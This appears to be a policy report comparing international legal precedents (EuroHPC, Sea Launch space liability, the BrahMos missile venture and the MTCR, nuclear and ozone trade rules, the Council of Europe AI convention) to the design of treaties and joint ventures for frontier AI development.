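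The bridge powers would start far behind the United States and China. By their own count, known AI computing power in October 2025 was equivalent to 1,079,000 H100 chips in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other six G7 countries together. American companies expected to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, while the EU had committed a little over €20 billion. The partnership would have to rely on better methods and on researchers willing to return home. Of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. This figure is less encouraging than it sounds, because it includes people born outside those two countries who now work for American companies.

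### EuroHPC, a partnership that already exists

The bridge powers' plan relies heavily on the European High-Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), which buys and runs supercomputers. Its members are the EU, the participating states and industry associations. An EU regulation created EuroHPC, so they did not have to negotiate a separate treaty.

A country outside the EU can become a participating state in EuroHPC if it has an association agreement with a relevant EU funding programme and accepts EuroHPC's statutes. Britain joined in 2024 through the research programme Horizon Europe and takes part in the work that programme funds. A state can therefore join one part of the venture without joining the EU or taking part in the whole of EuroHPC's programme.

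On 16 January 2026 EU governments approved an amendment that lets EuroHPC work with private companies to develop "AI gigafactories", very large data centres for training and running models (Agence Europe's *Creation of artificial intelligence gigafactories officially approved by EU Council* (2026)). The governments plan up to five, and one gigafactory may have sites in several countries (UKTIN's *European Council adopts position on the updated regulation to create AI gigafactories*). EuroHPC's other members must at least match any additional EU money for the gigafactories, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

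The rules on foreign control depend on more than where a company is registered. Open Future's *Council Regulation amending the EuroHPC Regulation* (2026) describes a majority-ownership rule for the groups of companies that build gigafactories, presumably to keep control in Europe, and a ban on "high-risk vendors" in their supply chains. Under the European Commission's 2025 proposal, which EU Monitor reproduces, if people or companies in a non-EU country directly or indirectly controlled a company that wanted to use a gigafactory, its access would depend on an agreement between EuroHPC and that country. A German subsidiary of an American firm would count as foreign-controlled under that wording. Manus changed its legal position by moving to Singapore, but under this kind of test, moving would not help unless control of the company also changed.

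### Why states cannot hide behind an organisation

Suppose several states have promised by treaty not to train models above a certain size, and then set up an international organisation that trains such models. An organisation like Intelsat is a legal person separate from its members, and can own property and sign contracts. The law normally treats its conduct as its own and not its members', and it has no duties under a treaty it has not joined. The states might therefore argue that nobody has broken the promise.

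Article 61 in the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of international organizations* (2011) blocks this argument. A member state is responsible if three conditions hold:

1. The organisation has authority over the same subject as one of the state's international obligations.
2. The state takes advantage of this and causes the organisation to do something in order to get round the obligation.
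3. The act would have breached the obligation if the state had done it itself.

It makes no difference whether the organisation has broken any rule that applies to it. The Commission's commentary adds that there must be a significant link between the state's conduct and the organisation's. The state must also have intended to avoid its obligation.

The European Court of Human Rights reasoned in a similar way in *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999). Two men who had worked at the European Space Agency in Germany tried to sue it over their employment, but German courts accepted that it was immune from lawsuits. The European Court held that states could not free themselves from their human rights duties by handing powers to an organisation. The men still lost, because they had another reasonable way to pursue their claims.

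Article 61 would affect the members of Forethought's project very differently. The United States could pass an ordinary decision with its own votes alone, so it would be fairly easy to show that it had caused a forbidden training run. This would be much harder to show for a founder with 2% of the votes, and practically impossible if that founder had voted against the run. Article 61 would not apply to a member that had never joined the treaty limiting training, because that member would have no obligation to circumvent.

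The article also applies only to organisations that states create under international law. Urenco is a company under national law, so a state that used a similar company to train a model would come under the ordinary rules of attribution. The 2011 articles are also not a treaty, and the UN General Assembly only took note of them that December, as *The Articles on the Responsibility of International Organisations* records.

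Treaty drafters can write firmer rules. Intelsat's Assembly could order measures to stop the organisation's activities from conflicting with a general treaty that at least two-thirds of its members had joined. An AI project could have the same rule, perhaps with a lower threshold. A treaty could also require each party to prevent forbidden training runs by any organisation it belongs to, as far as its votes and its control of the sites allow. This duty would apply without proof of an intention to evade the treaty.

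### Concentrated power, a faster race and reluctant companies

The most obvious danger is that whoever controls the project would control the most powerful AI in the world. Belfield accepts that going from perhaps four leading developers to one would concentrate power and could spread a single mistaken method everywhere. The counterargument is that training costs are already driving out all but a few companies, and that courts and parliaments could supervise a public project. Forethought adds that partner governments would insist on checks because each would fear the others.

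This is a good argument for preferring a coalition to a purely American government project. It is a much weaker argument for preferring a coalition to several regulated companies, and Forethought lists concentrated power among its main doubts about that comparison. In another note in the series, Forethought warns that the first project to build AGI could in effect become a world government. Its draft treaty is therefore temporary, and members would have to agree on permanent terms by 2045 or within five years of AGI, whichever came first. The United States accepted a smaller vote in Intelsat's permanent agreement because its technical lead was shrinking. A country whose lead was growing would have less reason to keep such a promise.

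A shared project might also speed up the race. Forethought wants it to pay for training runs three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise carry out, and admits that AGI would then arrive sooner. Forethought would accept this because a project far ahead of its rivals could pause for a few months at a dangerous moment. That benefit depends on the size of the lead and on whether the project would actually pause. If China stayed outside and stole the weights or caught up, the world would have faster progress and no pause. People who think nobody can yet build such systems safely will find the tradeoff unacceptable in any case, and the draft ban on superintelligence by Scher and colleagues would forbid the attempt.

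Belfield argues that an alliance could ease rivals' fears by being open. It would struggle to hide a large training run or plan a surprise attack, because too many governments and companies would know. It could also show adversaries edited safety tests or let inspectors in. This might reassure China somewhat, though the alliance would still deny it advanced chips. The bridge powers would add another competitor at the frontier, and Abecassis and colleagues hope it would compete on reliability and attract researchers who dislike the secrecy of private laboratories.

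The leading companies may not want to take part. Belfield rules out nationalisation, since buying the companies would cost trillions of dollars and seizing them would bring years of lawsuits. Both American-led plans therefore let companies earn money from the project. Another note in Forethought's series suggests restricting only the most dangerous abilities, especially the automation of AI research, and leaving companies free to develop others. Forethought is unsure whether developers can separate the dangerous abilities from the rest.

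Money alone may not persuade companies that can already raise hundreds of billions of dollars. They might value faster permits, more electricity and a guaranteed supply of chips, all of which governments can provide. Belfield's plan to sell the best chips to the partnership first would put the most pressure on them, but only the American government could impose that rule on Nvidia and its largest customers. Allied governments could withhold Dutch chipmaking machines or Taiwanese chips, and Forethought lists such threats among the ways to bring the United States into a shared project. But Belfield points out that the East Asian allies rely on American military protection, which makes the threat hard to believe.

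## Sea Launch: a private venture for which states answer under space law

Sea Launch put satellites into orbit from a converted oil platform in the Pacific. American, Russian, Ukrainian and Norwegian companies formed it in 1995, and it launched rockets from 1999 to 2014. Older treaties already made governments answer for what companies do in space, although the partners, unlike Intelsat's members, did not need a treaty of their own.

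### Four partners and a platform at sea

Boeing held 40% of the venture and prepared the satellites for launch. Energia of Moscow held 25% and supplied the rocket's upper stage. The Norwegian shipbuilder Kvaerner held 20% and operated the platform and a command ship. Yuzhnoye of Ukraine held 15% and supplied the rocket's first two stages. *Launch Services* (Van Fenema, 2000) reports that the company's seat was in the Cayman Islands, a British territory, and that both vessels were registered in Liberia. Their home port was Long Beach, California.

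The rockets launched from the equator near 154° west, since the Earth's rotation helps them most at the equator. According to the *Environmental Finding Document* (1999) from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, the site was about 340 km from the nearest inhabited island and just outside the economic zone of Kiribati. It was in international waters, so a rule based only on the place of launch would have made no state responsible.

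### Answering for private companies

Article VI of the *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States* (1967), known as the Outer Space Treaty, makes each party responsible for its "national activities in outer space", including those of "non-governmental entities". This is stricter than the ordinary rules of attribution, under which a state is not usually responsible for what a private company does. Article VI also requires "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party" for private activities.

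If a company put a nuclear weapon into orbit, which the treaty forbids states to do, the company's state would be responsible even if no official had ordered or known about the launch. A government must also continue to supervise a company after granting it a licence.

The treaty does not define "national activities" or explain how to identify the "appropriate" state. For Sea Launch, that could have been Britain, where the law treated the company as belonging to a British territory, or the United States, where its leading partner was based. According to *Outer Space Liability for Damages*, an entry in a legal encyclopedia, several states can be responsible for one private activity. A party cannot escape its obligations by choosing a partner that has not joined the treaty, since Article XIII covers what parties do "jointly with other States" and does not require those states to be members.

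### Which states would have paid

Who pays for an accident depends mainly on the *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972), known as the Liability Convention, rather than on Article VI. The Convention makes every "launching State" liable, meaning any state that launches an object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility from which the object leaves. A launching State must pay for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight even if nobody was careless. It must pay for damage to another state's spacecraft in orbit only if the victim shows fault.

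Kerrest (1997), in *Launching Spacecraft from the Sea and the Outer Space Treaty*, applied this definition to Sea Launch before its first flight:

| State | Connection with the venture | Launching state? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Boeing managed the project | Yes, in Kerrest's view |
| Russia | Energia directed the launch technically | Yes, in Kerrest's view |
| United Kingdom | The company had Cayman nationality | Arguably |
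| Liberia | The platform and ship flew its flag, so they may count as its "facility" | Yes, if so |
| Ukraine | Yuzhnoye supplied most of the rocket | Doubtful |
| Norway | Kvaerner provided the vessels | Doubtful |
| The customer's state | It, or one of its companies, ordered the launch | Depends on the meaning of "procures" |

In *Legal Considerations Affecting Commercial Space Launches From International Territory* (1999), NASA lawyers Frankle and Steptoe found no clear-cut answer to which states would be liable, but thought several would probably be liable together. They searched the negotiating record for the meaning of "procures" and concluded that it meant active and substantial participation. Japan's delegation had said during the negotiations that building a space object was not enough by itself. The Russian text doesn't help much, because it uses a word closer to "organises".

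The customer's involvement can add more launching states. In March 2000 a Sea Launch rocket failed, destroying a satellite that ICO, a London company, was going to use. Hughes, an American company, had built the satellite and ordered the launch. On a broad reading of "procures", the companies' involvement alone might have made both the United States and the United Kingdom launching states.

Now suppose that a falling rocket stage had caused $100 million of damage in a country that had joined the Liability Convention:

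1. The country would present its claim through diplomatic channels, normally within a year. It would not have to prove negligence.
2. It could demand the whole $100 million from any launching state that had joined the convention, because states that launch an object jointly are jointly and severally liable. Suppose it chose the United States.
3. The United States could then seek contributions from the other participants. The convention does not fix their shares but lets them agree on a division.
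4. If the four partners' governments had agreed to follow the companies' shareholdings, the United States would bear $40 million, Russia $25 million, Norway $20 million and Ukraine $15 million.
5. If Russia refused to pay, the United States would be left with $65 million. The victim would still have received everything.

Frankle and Steptoe report that Liberia had not joined the convention in 1999, so the victim could not have used it against Liberia. The victim could still have claimed the full sum from the other states. A party that works with a non-party therefore risks having to pay the non-party's share, which gives it a good reason to settle terms before the launch.

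States can also divide liability by stages. *A new look at the "launching State"* (Schrogl and Davies, 2002) reports that China's practice is to accept liability towards its partners only until the satellite reaches its proper orbit, after which the state that controls the satellite pays. The European Space Agency (ESA) explains the logic with the example of an Australian satellite on an American rocket, where neither country wants to pay for the part it doesn't control.

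Such agreements work only if the partners are able and willing to pay. According to the Cornell International Law Journal, when Sea Launch went bankrupt in 2009, Boeing alone bore the liability for its loan guarantees, although the partners had agreed to share these costs. Those were private debts, but a government could have the same trouble collecting from its partners.

The Liability Convention also protects victims only in part. If a year of diplomacy does not settle a claim, either state can ask for a three-member Claims Commission, but its decision is binding only if both states have agreed to that. Otherwise, they only have to consider it in good faith. The convention also excludes foreigners taking part in the operation, so it would not have covered an engineer from a non-launching state injured on the command ship during a launch.

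### Two governments want to license it

The United States required Sea Launch to get a launch licence although the company was foreign, only 40% American-owned and launched from international waters. American law covers foreign companies that launch from there if an American person or company controls them, unless the United States has agreed to leave jurisdiction to another government. The FAA decided that Boeing controlled Sea Launch.

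The licence let American officials examine the plan in detail. Sea Launch had accepted a limit of one in a million on expected casualties, and had moved the launch site away from South America so that the first two stages would fall far from land. The regulator also met officials from Kiribati and Ecuador, who had no vote in the venture but lived closer to its risks than most Americans. It made the licence conditional on approval of an environmental monitoring plan.

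Licensees must also buy insurance or show that they can pay for damage. If claims exceed the required amount, the government may pay the excess, up to a ceiling, under a procedure in American law. In the $100 million example, an insurer would probably have paid first.

The Privy Council's *Outer Space Act 1986 (Cayman Islands) Order 1998* (1998) extended British space licensing to Cayman companies from November 1998, four months before Sea Launch's test flight. The order does not name Sea Launch, but its timing suggests that Britain also wanted a say over the venture. Van Fenema reports that in May 1999 the American regulator consulted the British National Space Centre about jurisdiction, and then licensed the second launch itself.

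Ukraine had a commercial reason to accept American control. Under a trade agreement in force from 1996, its rocket makers could launch five satellites to high orbits for international customers on their own, and eleven more through a joint venture with an American company. The venture needed an American licence, and the American partner had to keep actual control. A foreign rocket maker thus came under American supervision in return for market access, without becoming an American company.

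### Boeing's $10 million penalty

A rocket that launches satellites uses much of the same technology as a long-range missile, so Boeing also needed an export licence to share technical information with its partners. On 27 July 1998 the State Department withdrew that licence. According to Boeing's *State Department Reinstates Sea Launch License* (1998), the company had disclosed that it might have transferred information without proper approval.

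The department charged Boeing with more than 200 violations in its work with the Russian and Ukrainian companies, according to Aviation Week's *$10-Million Fine Clears Sea Launch for Restart*. The Seattle Times' *Boeing pays $15 million fine* (2006) says the unlicensed sharing also involved Norwegian and German partners. Boeing agreed to pay $10 million, then the largest civil penalty under the Arms Export Control Act, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing to Pay $10-Million Sea Launch Fine* (1998). The department suspended $2.5 million so that Boeing could spend it on compliance over three years (Gregson, *BOEING FINED $10M IN SEA LAUNCH PROBE*, 1998). Boeing got its licence back on 30 September.

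The two-month suspension may have worried the partners more than the fine, which was 2% of a $500 million project. But neither penalty could undo what Boeing's engineers had already told their colleagues. The space treaties played no part in the case, because they regulate what states and companies do in space and contain no general ban on sharing rocket designs.

The governments later wrote rules specifically for Sea Launch. The US trade agreement with Ukraine, reproduced by JAXA, the Japanese space agency, required a separate technology-protection agreement before any American satellite flew on a Ukrainian rocket. The United States and Ukraine signed one for Sea Launch on 29 September 1999, shortly before its first commercial launch, according to a record by Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith in *Executive Agreements Database*. The matching agreement with Russia took effect only in July 2007,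 eight years after the rockets began to fly, according to another record by Hathaway and colleagues.

### The case for making states answer for AI

An AI treaty could copy Article VI almost word for word. Each party would be responsible for AI development by its companies, and would have to license and supervise it. If a company broke a limit on training, the other parties would not have to prove that a minister had ordered the training run. The government also could not defend itself by showing it had tried reasonably hard to stop the company, as it might under a duty to prevent violations.

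Kerrest makes the best argument for adding liability as well. A company can choose where to register and which flag to fly, and competition will push some companies towards the least demanding state. If several states are liable, choosing a lax one doesn't release the rest. Each of them has money at stake and will want to inspect the work, and victims can still recover something if the company has no money. Kerrest attributes the wide reach of national space laws to governments' fear of paying for launches they cannot control. The American licence for a Cayman company fits that explanation well, although Frankle and Steptoe put more weight on the economic benefit of having the business in the United States.

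For AI, the equivalent of a launching state could be any state whose company trains a model or orders the training, or whose territory holds the data centre. If a company then moved its registration, as Manus did, it would add a liable state without removing the old ones, as long as the people in control or the computers stayed where they were. The territorial test should work better than it did for Sea Launch, because large data centres are on land.

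### A rocket is easier to find than a training run

Sea Launch broadcast warnings to ships for five days before each launch, and anyone nearby could see the rocket, so the time and place were clear. A training run is harder to observe. A developer can split it between several countries, stop it, and continue months later from a saved copy of the model, and a data centre looks the same from outside whatever its chips are doing.

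A treaty would have to create a record of a training run's date and place, for instance by requiring a licence before any run above a set amount of compute and a separate report from the data centre's operator. For companies that complied honestly, this record would be much like a launch licence. If a company hid its run, there would be no record, and the states that were supposed to pay might never learn of it.

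Tracing the damage to its source would be harder still. Investigators can often identify a piece of a rocket, but a model may cause harm years after its training, when a stranger runs a copy that several other people have altered. The victim's lawyers would have to show which training run was responsible, and every state involved would have a reason to blame a later run.

### Why governments would resist

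States would object to paying for other people's misuse. *Closing the Liability Loophole* points out that launching states already face this problem, because they remain liable for a satellite even after someone hijacks it. Hijacking a satellite is rare and difficult, but anyone can download and alter a model whose developer has published the weights. A government that accepted unlimited liability might forbid developers from publishing weights at all, which some people would welcome and others would see as a serious loss.

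Host countries would have particular reason to worry, because under the space rules a state that only lends its territory can face a claim for the entire damage. The United Arab Emirates could be in that position if an American customer trained a harmful model in Abu Dhabi, so it would presumably demand an American promise of reimbursement before letting the customer in.

Frankle and Steptoe opposed new treaty rules even for rockets. They argued that uncertainty about liability had not stopped Sea Launch or its governments, that states had paid very few claims, and that national licensing and insurance could protect victims. They also rejected the idea that licensing a launch should by itself make a state liable, because governments would then have a reason not to license. That concern applies strongly to AI, where a government might prefer not to know about a run if approving it meant paying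 for the consequences. Their argument about insurance is weaker for AI, because insurers had decades of rocket failures from which to estimate a price and have nothing similar for a model that might disable power grids in several countries.

The history of space law also makes it hard to simply copy its rule for AI. As Perry (2026) recounts, space law took shape in the 1960s and 1970s, when the American and Soviet governments dominated space. They risked little by promising to answer for private companies, because there were hardly any. AI companies are already rich and politically powerful, and their governments would know how much they were taking on by making the same promise.

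Such rules are also hard to improve later. Sea Launch prompted the UN's space committee to review the term "launching State" from 2000 to 2002, but the United States would not accept an agenda item that could lead to an official interpretation or amendment. According to Schrogl and Davies, the review's chairman and secretary, it ended by recommending national licensing laws, agreements to divide liability and more consistent practice. A broader definition would have let victims claim from more states, but it would also have made companies satisfy more regulators, some with little information about the rocket.

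The duty to license and supervise is the part most worth borrowing. A treaty could also adopt a narrower form of joint liability, limited in amount and time, for damage that investigators can trace to a run that a state licensed or should have licensed. If liability covered only licensed runs, a government could avoid it by not checking for unlicensed ones. Even then, liability would work mainly by making governments careful beforehand, since no state could pay for a catastrophe on the scale that some supporters of an AI treaty fear.

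## BrahMos: a missile built by a member and a non-member of a control regime

BrahMos Aerospace, a company that India and Russia set up in 1998, makes a supersonic cruise missile. At the time, Russia belonged to the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of states that restrain their missile exports, and India did not. Before India joined, the missile had a declared range of 290 km, just under the 300 km at which the group's controls on complete missiles begin. India joined the regime in June 2016, and less than nine months later the company tested a version that could fly more than 400 km.

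### A promise about exports

The G7 countries formed the MTCR in 1987, and it now has 35 members. It describes itself as an "informal political understanding" and not a treaty, so ignoring its rules does not by itself break international law. The members agree on a list of goods and on guidelines for exporting them, and each member applies the guidelines through its own export law and at its own discretion. The regime has no inspectors, and all its decisions, including those on new members, need consensus.

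Category I of the list contains the most sensitive items, chiefly rockets, cruise missiles and drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. A simple nuclear warhead weighs roughly 500 kg. Under the MTCR's guidelines, governments start from a "strong presumption to deny" any Category I export, whatever its purpose. They may approve one on rare occasions if the recipient's government makes binding promises about how it will use the item and whether it will pass it on. The guidelines ban outright only the export of factories for Category I items.

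Category II includes other complete missiles with a range of at least 300 km, whatever their payload. These need an export licence, but the presumption of denial applies only if the exporting government thinks the buyer wants them for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

| Missile | Category as a complete missile |
|---|---|
| Flies 290 km with a 300 kg warhead | Neither |
| Flies 450 km with a 300 kg warhead | II, unless it could also carry 500 kg for 300 km |
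| Flies 300 km with a 500 kg warhead | I |

Because each government judges for itself, a member can also loosen the rules on its own. *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (Ford, 2020) describes how the United States tried to reform the controls on some drones and then adopted a national policy on how it would apply the presumption of denial to them.

### Ten kilometres under the limit

The two governments founded the venture on 12 February 1998 with an agreement on the "Joint Development and Production" of the missile. Carnegie Endowment's *The BrahMos Is Just Beginning* (2015) gives the agreement's full title. India's state defence research agency, the DRDO, owns 50.5% and the Russian rocket company NPO Mashinostroyenia owns 49.5%. BrahMos Aerospace's *About JV* adds that the governments extended the agreement indefinitely in 2014. The Russian company contributed expertise in ramjet engines,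 and the DRDO contributed navigation systems, software and mobile launchers. Maniktalia's *BrahMos* (2023) reports that Russia was to fund its share from money India owed it.

When Russia sent missile technology to the joint venture, the transfer counted as an export under the regime's guidelines, even though Russia was a part-owner. The guidelines apply to transfers to any place beyond the exporting government's "jurisdiction or control", and the company was in India, with Russia holding a minority stake.

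According to Maniktalia, the partners deliberately kept the range to 290 km because of the regime. Russia already had the technology for a longer range. Its own Oniks missile uses the same engine technology, differs little from BrahMos and flies 600 km. When the partners later decided to go beyond 600 km, The Hindu's *Range of BrahMos to be doubled* cited sources who said this would take only "slight re-engineering". Naval News' *Indian Navy Tests BrahMos Missile With 'Enhanced Range' of 900 km* mentions software changes and smaller components in the propulsion system. The 290 km missile must already have contained most of what the longer-range one needed.

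The limit therefore kept India from having a long-range missile for some years, but it did little to stop Indian engineers from learning how to build one. Russia protected the most valuable knowledge, the engine design, by selling India complete engines and keeping the design to itself. No rule of the regime forced Russia to do this, and it also had a commercial reason to. Maniktalia says India tried extensively to obtain the engine technology and failed, and in 2023 India was still developing its own engine.

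A limit on training compute would invite the same behaviour. An AI venture with an outsider that stopped training at about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP would be proportionally as close to the American investment rule's limit of 10²⁵ as BrahMos's range was to 300 km. The partners could save the model and resume training once the rule changed, without re-engineering anything. A treaty could count the later training as part of the same run, but someone would have to keep track of the saved copy.

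Maniktalia also writes that Russia would have violated the regime if it had helped India, a non-member, build a missile with a range above 300 km. This goes further than the regime's text. BrahMos carries a warhead of 200–300 kg, so a longer-range version would fall into Category II unless it could carry a 500 kg load by giving up some of its range. A missile that flies 600 km might well be able to do that. If it could not, Russia would have needed only to weigh the risks and issue a licence. Russia still kept the missile's range below 300 km for 18 years, although no court could have forced it to.

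Setting the range limit as a number, 300 km, probably helped keep Russia within it. Other governments can track a test flight and see roughly how far a missile went, so Russia could not have exceeded the limit secretly.

### What admission changed

India became the regime's 35th member on 27 June 2016. The next month, India's Ministry of External Affairs told parliament it expected easier access to high technology for the space programme and more industrial partnerships, including in defence (*Missile Technology Control Regime*, 2016). By October, India and Russia had agreed to double the missile's range to 600 km, according to Defense News' *India to double BrahMos cruise missile range* (2016).

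The longer-range version was tested on 11 March 2017. BrahMos Aerospace's *BRAHMOS Extended Range (ER) missile successfully test-fired* (2017) says India's membership "removed caps on range". Janes later put the range of an extended air-launched version at 450–500 km, and a DRDO (2019) news digest reported that the agency was working on a range of 800 km. For a later naval test, the authorities closed an area about 900 km long. Naval News takes this as a sign of the missile's reach, though such areas usually include a safety margin. The Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) reported plans in October for a version that could fly 1,500 km.

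India's admission to the MTCR left the written rules unchanged but altered the politics. The guidelines apply equally to exports to members and non-members, and the MTCR states that membership does not entitle a country to another member's technology. Even the ban on exporting Category I factories applies between members. But the members, including the United States, had admitted India by consensus, so none could easily object that Russia was arming an outsider.

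Membership also did not limit India's own missiles, because the regime tries to limit the spread of missiles by restricting what states export, not what they possess. India had a longer-range missile soon after joining, and in return for membership it accepted restraint on its exports. Masterson (2019) pointed out that India would have to consider the regime's limits when deciding which versions to export.

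Exports have since begun. *After Philippines & Vietnam, BrahMos export queue swells* (Rana, 2026) reports a $375 million contract with the Philippines, a deal with Vietnam worth an estimated $629 million and a memorandum with Indonesia. None of these countries belongs to the regime, and Rana still gives the missile's range as 290 km. The 300 km threshold, which used to apply to Russia's transfers to India, now applies to India's sales to its customers. The venture adds its own control, since Russia has a say in every sale.

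An AI agreement built on this model would restrict exports of chips and model weights to non-members, and would relax those restrictions for each country that joined. If a treaty limited training itself, however, a joint venture between a member and a non-member would face tighter restrictions once the non-member joined. Until then, the venture could move its largest training runs to the non-member's territory.

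Admitting a new member could also be harder today. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2022) reported that consensus in the missile regime had become even harder to reach since Russia invaded Ukraine, a fellow member.

### Inspect the goods or stop the trade

Treaties have dealt with non-parties more formally. A treaty cannot bind a state that has not agreed to it, but it can set the terms on which its members trade with that state.

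Under Article III, paragraph 2 of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a non-party that buys nuclear fuel from a member must let inspectors check the fuel. The rule covers India, which has nuclear weapons but counts as a state without them because it first tested one after the treaty's cut-off date. The rule is meant to let non-parties have a civilian nuclear industry without helping them make weapons.

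The condition applies only to the supplied goods, so a non-party can run an inspected reactor on imported fuel and an uninspected one nearby on its own fuel, as India did. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporting countries had formed after India's first nuclear test, closed this gap by adopting a guideline that members would normally supply a state without recognised nuclear weapons only if it accepted inspection of all its nuclear material. Negotiators of an AI treaty would face the same choice between inspecting only the data centre that received the members' chips and inspecting every large data centre in the country.

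The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, goes further and stops the trade. UNEP's *Article 4* requires each party to ban imports of the first group of listed chemicals from non-parties as of 1 January 1990, and later extends the ban to other groups. It also restricts exports to non-parties. *Non-party trade provisions in multilateral environmental agreements* presents rules of this kind as a defence against free riding. Without them, a country could stay outside the treaty, keep making the cheap old chemicals and sell them to members whose factories had stopped making them.

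A state could keep its trade without signing the protocol if it met the same standard as members. Under paragraph 8 of Article 4, the parties may allow trade with a non-party if they find that it complies with the controls and it has submitted data to show this. UNEP's *Decision IV/17C* is one of several decisions on such countries, and a companion decision dealt with Colombia.

Every member of the United Nations has now joined the Montreal Protocol. The trade ban probably contributed, but a fund also paid developing countries to convert their factories, and chemical companies had substitutes to sell. Nobody can say how many states would have joined just to keep trading.

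The Chemical Weapons Convention bans trade in a narrower set of goods. Its Schedule 2 lists chemicals that can be used as weapons or to make them but also have some industrial uses, such as thiodiglycol, which goes into both inks and mustard gas. Since April 2000, three years after it took effect, the convention has barred members from trading these chemicals with non-parties. Members may still export the more common chemicals in Schedule 3 to a non-party if its government certifies how they will be used. The ban keeps ingredients away from states that have not renounced chemical weapons, and it makes staying outside costly for their chemical industries. Nearly every state has joined, but Egypt and North Korea have not. A ban seems to persuade states that need the trade but to have little effect on those that see joining as a threat to their security.

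### An exemption for one country

India wanted foreign reactors and fuel but would not give up its nuclear weapons or open its military sites to inspectors. On 6 September 2008, the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted by consensus an American proposal to make an exception for India, according to the group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008). Members could now supply India's inspected civilian plants even though its military plants stayed closed.

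The Nuclear Suppliers Group recorded the commitments India had made in return, which included following the group's export guidelines, continuing a voluntary halt to nuclear tests and working towards a treaty to end production of material for bombs. India also undertook to separate its civilian plants from its military ones. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers' Group (NSG)* (2008) states the decision's aims, which include preventing the further spread of nuclear weapons and influencing the commitments of "all states", not only those in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

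India's prime minister welcomed the end of the country's "decades long isolation from the nuclear mainstream" (Singh, 2008, *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group*). The group's exemption let India buy uranium and reactors abroad. Imported fuel could also leave more Indian uranium for the uninspected plants, so the exemption may have helped the weapons programme even if no foreign material entered it.

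WILPF, the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, said the exemption violated the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That claim is hard to reconcile with Article III, which requires inspection only of the supplied material. The critics have a better argument that the exemption clearly departed from a policy the treaty's members agreed on in 1995, under which new supply deals should require inspection of all the recipient's nuclear material.

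### Drawn in, or paid to stay out?

India's later conduct is the best evidence that cooperation draws outsiders into control regimes. Chaurasiya (2024) notes that within 15 years of the nuclear deal, India joined the missile regime, the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Australia Group, which coordinates controls on chemical and biological exports. The Arms Control Association's *India Joins Ballistic Missile Initiatives* (2016) reports that India also subscribed to a voluntary code on openness about ballistic missiles in June 2016. India now applies most of the exporters' rules to its own sales, after they had shut it out for decades.

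But none of these arrangements is a treaty, and none required India to give up a weapon it had. India still hasn't joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. BrahMos is also hard to credit with drawing India into the missile regime, since the venture ran for 18 years before India joined. The range limit gave India one more reason to join, alongside the space technology and industrial partnerships that its government mentioned to parliament.

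The exemption arguably rewarded India for staying out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries that had joined the treaty had given up nuclear weapons to get civilian trade, but India got the trade without giving up its weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2008) called the decision "a nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions" and denied that it brought India into the mainstream.

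It is harder to show that the reward tempted other states. By 2008, 189 states had ratified the treaty, so very few remained outside it to be tempted. Chaurasiya describes India as the only non-signatory to have received such an exemption. Pakistan has also wanted one but has not received it. The reward may instead have made members less willing to accept stricter rules, but this is difficult to measure.

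Both readings fit India fairly well, because it joined the groups that offered it something and stayed out of the treaty that would have required it to give up its weapons. An AI treaty would have many more outsiders in its early years, and they would watch how members treated the first large one. If that country got chips and joint ventures while it kept training whatever it liked, other governments would have good reason to wait for the same offer. The Montreal Protocol's treatment of Colombia is a safer precedent than the Indian exemption, because Colombia had to meet the members' own standard before it could trade.

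## The Council of Europe's AI convention: which private work it covers

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 European states, separate from the European Union. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the first AI treaty intended to be legally binding. States that join promise to keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, whereas the missile regime that India joined restrains exports. The convention does not limit training, ban trade with non-parties or include an assistance clause. Its effect on a joint venture depends mostly on Article 3, which treats private AI work done for governments differently from other private work.

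### One ratification out of five

The Council of Europe adopted the convention on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature in Vilnius that September. Countries outside Europe can also join. Eleven non-member states, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Australia, helped draft the convention, according to a Council of Europe summary, and any of them may sign it. Other non-members, including China, India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, must wait until it is in force and then be invited by unanimous consent of the parties. The UAE, which hosts the Abu Dhabi campus, therefore could not join today.

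The Dutch government register Overheid.nl, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, listed 21 signatories in late October 2026: the EU, fifteen Council of Europe members (including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine), the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. Only the EU had ratified the convention, on 15 May 2026. The European Parliament had given its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, as European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports.

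The convention enters into force only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. Once these conditions are met, three months must pass, and the convention takes effect on the first day of the following month. If four more ratifications had arrived in December 2026, it would have taken effect on 1 April 2027.

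Until the convention enters into force, it binds nobody to its main duties. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed must still avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, but that duty would hardly stop the state from approving an ordinary AI venture.

### Article 3, clause by clause

The convention (Council of Europe, 2024) covers activities at any stage of an AI system's life that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Article 3 sorts these activities by who carries them out and for what purpose.

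Paragraph 1(a) requires a party to apply the whole convention to public authorities and "private actors acting on their behalf". This test is broader than the ordinary rules of attribution. The convention's explanatory report includes companies working under a contract with a public authority among these private actors. Nobody has to show that an official ordered the particular act that caused the harm.

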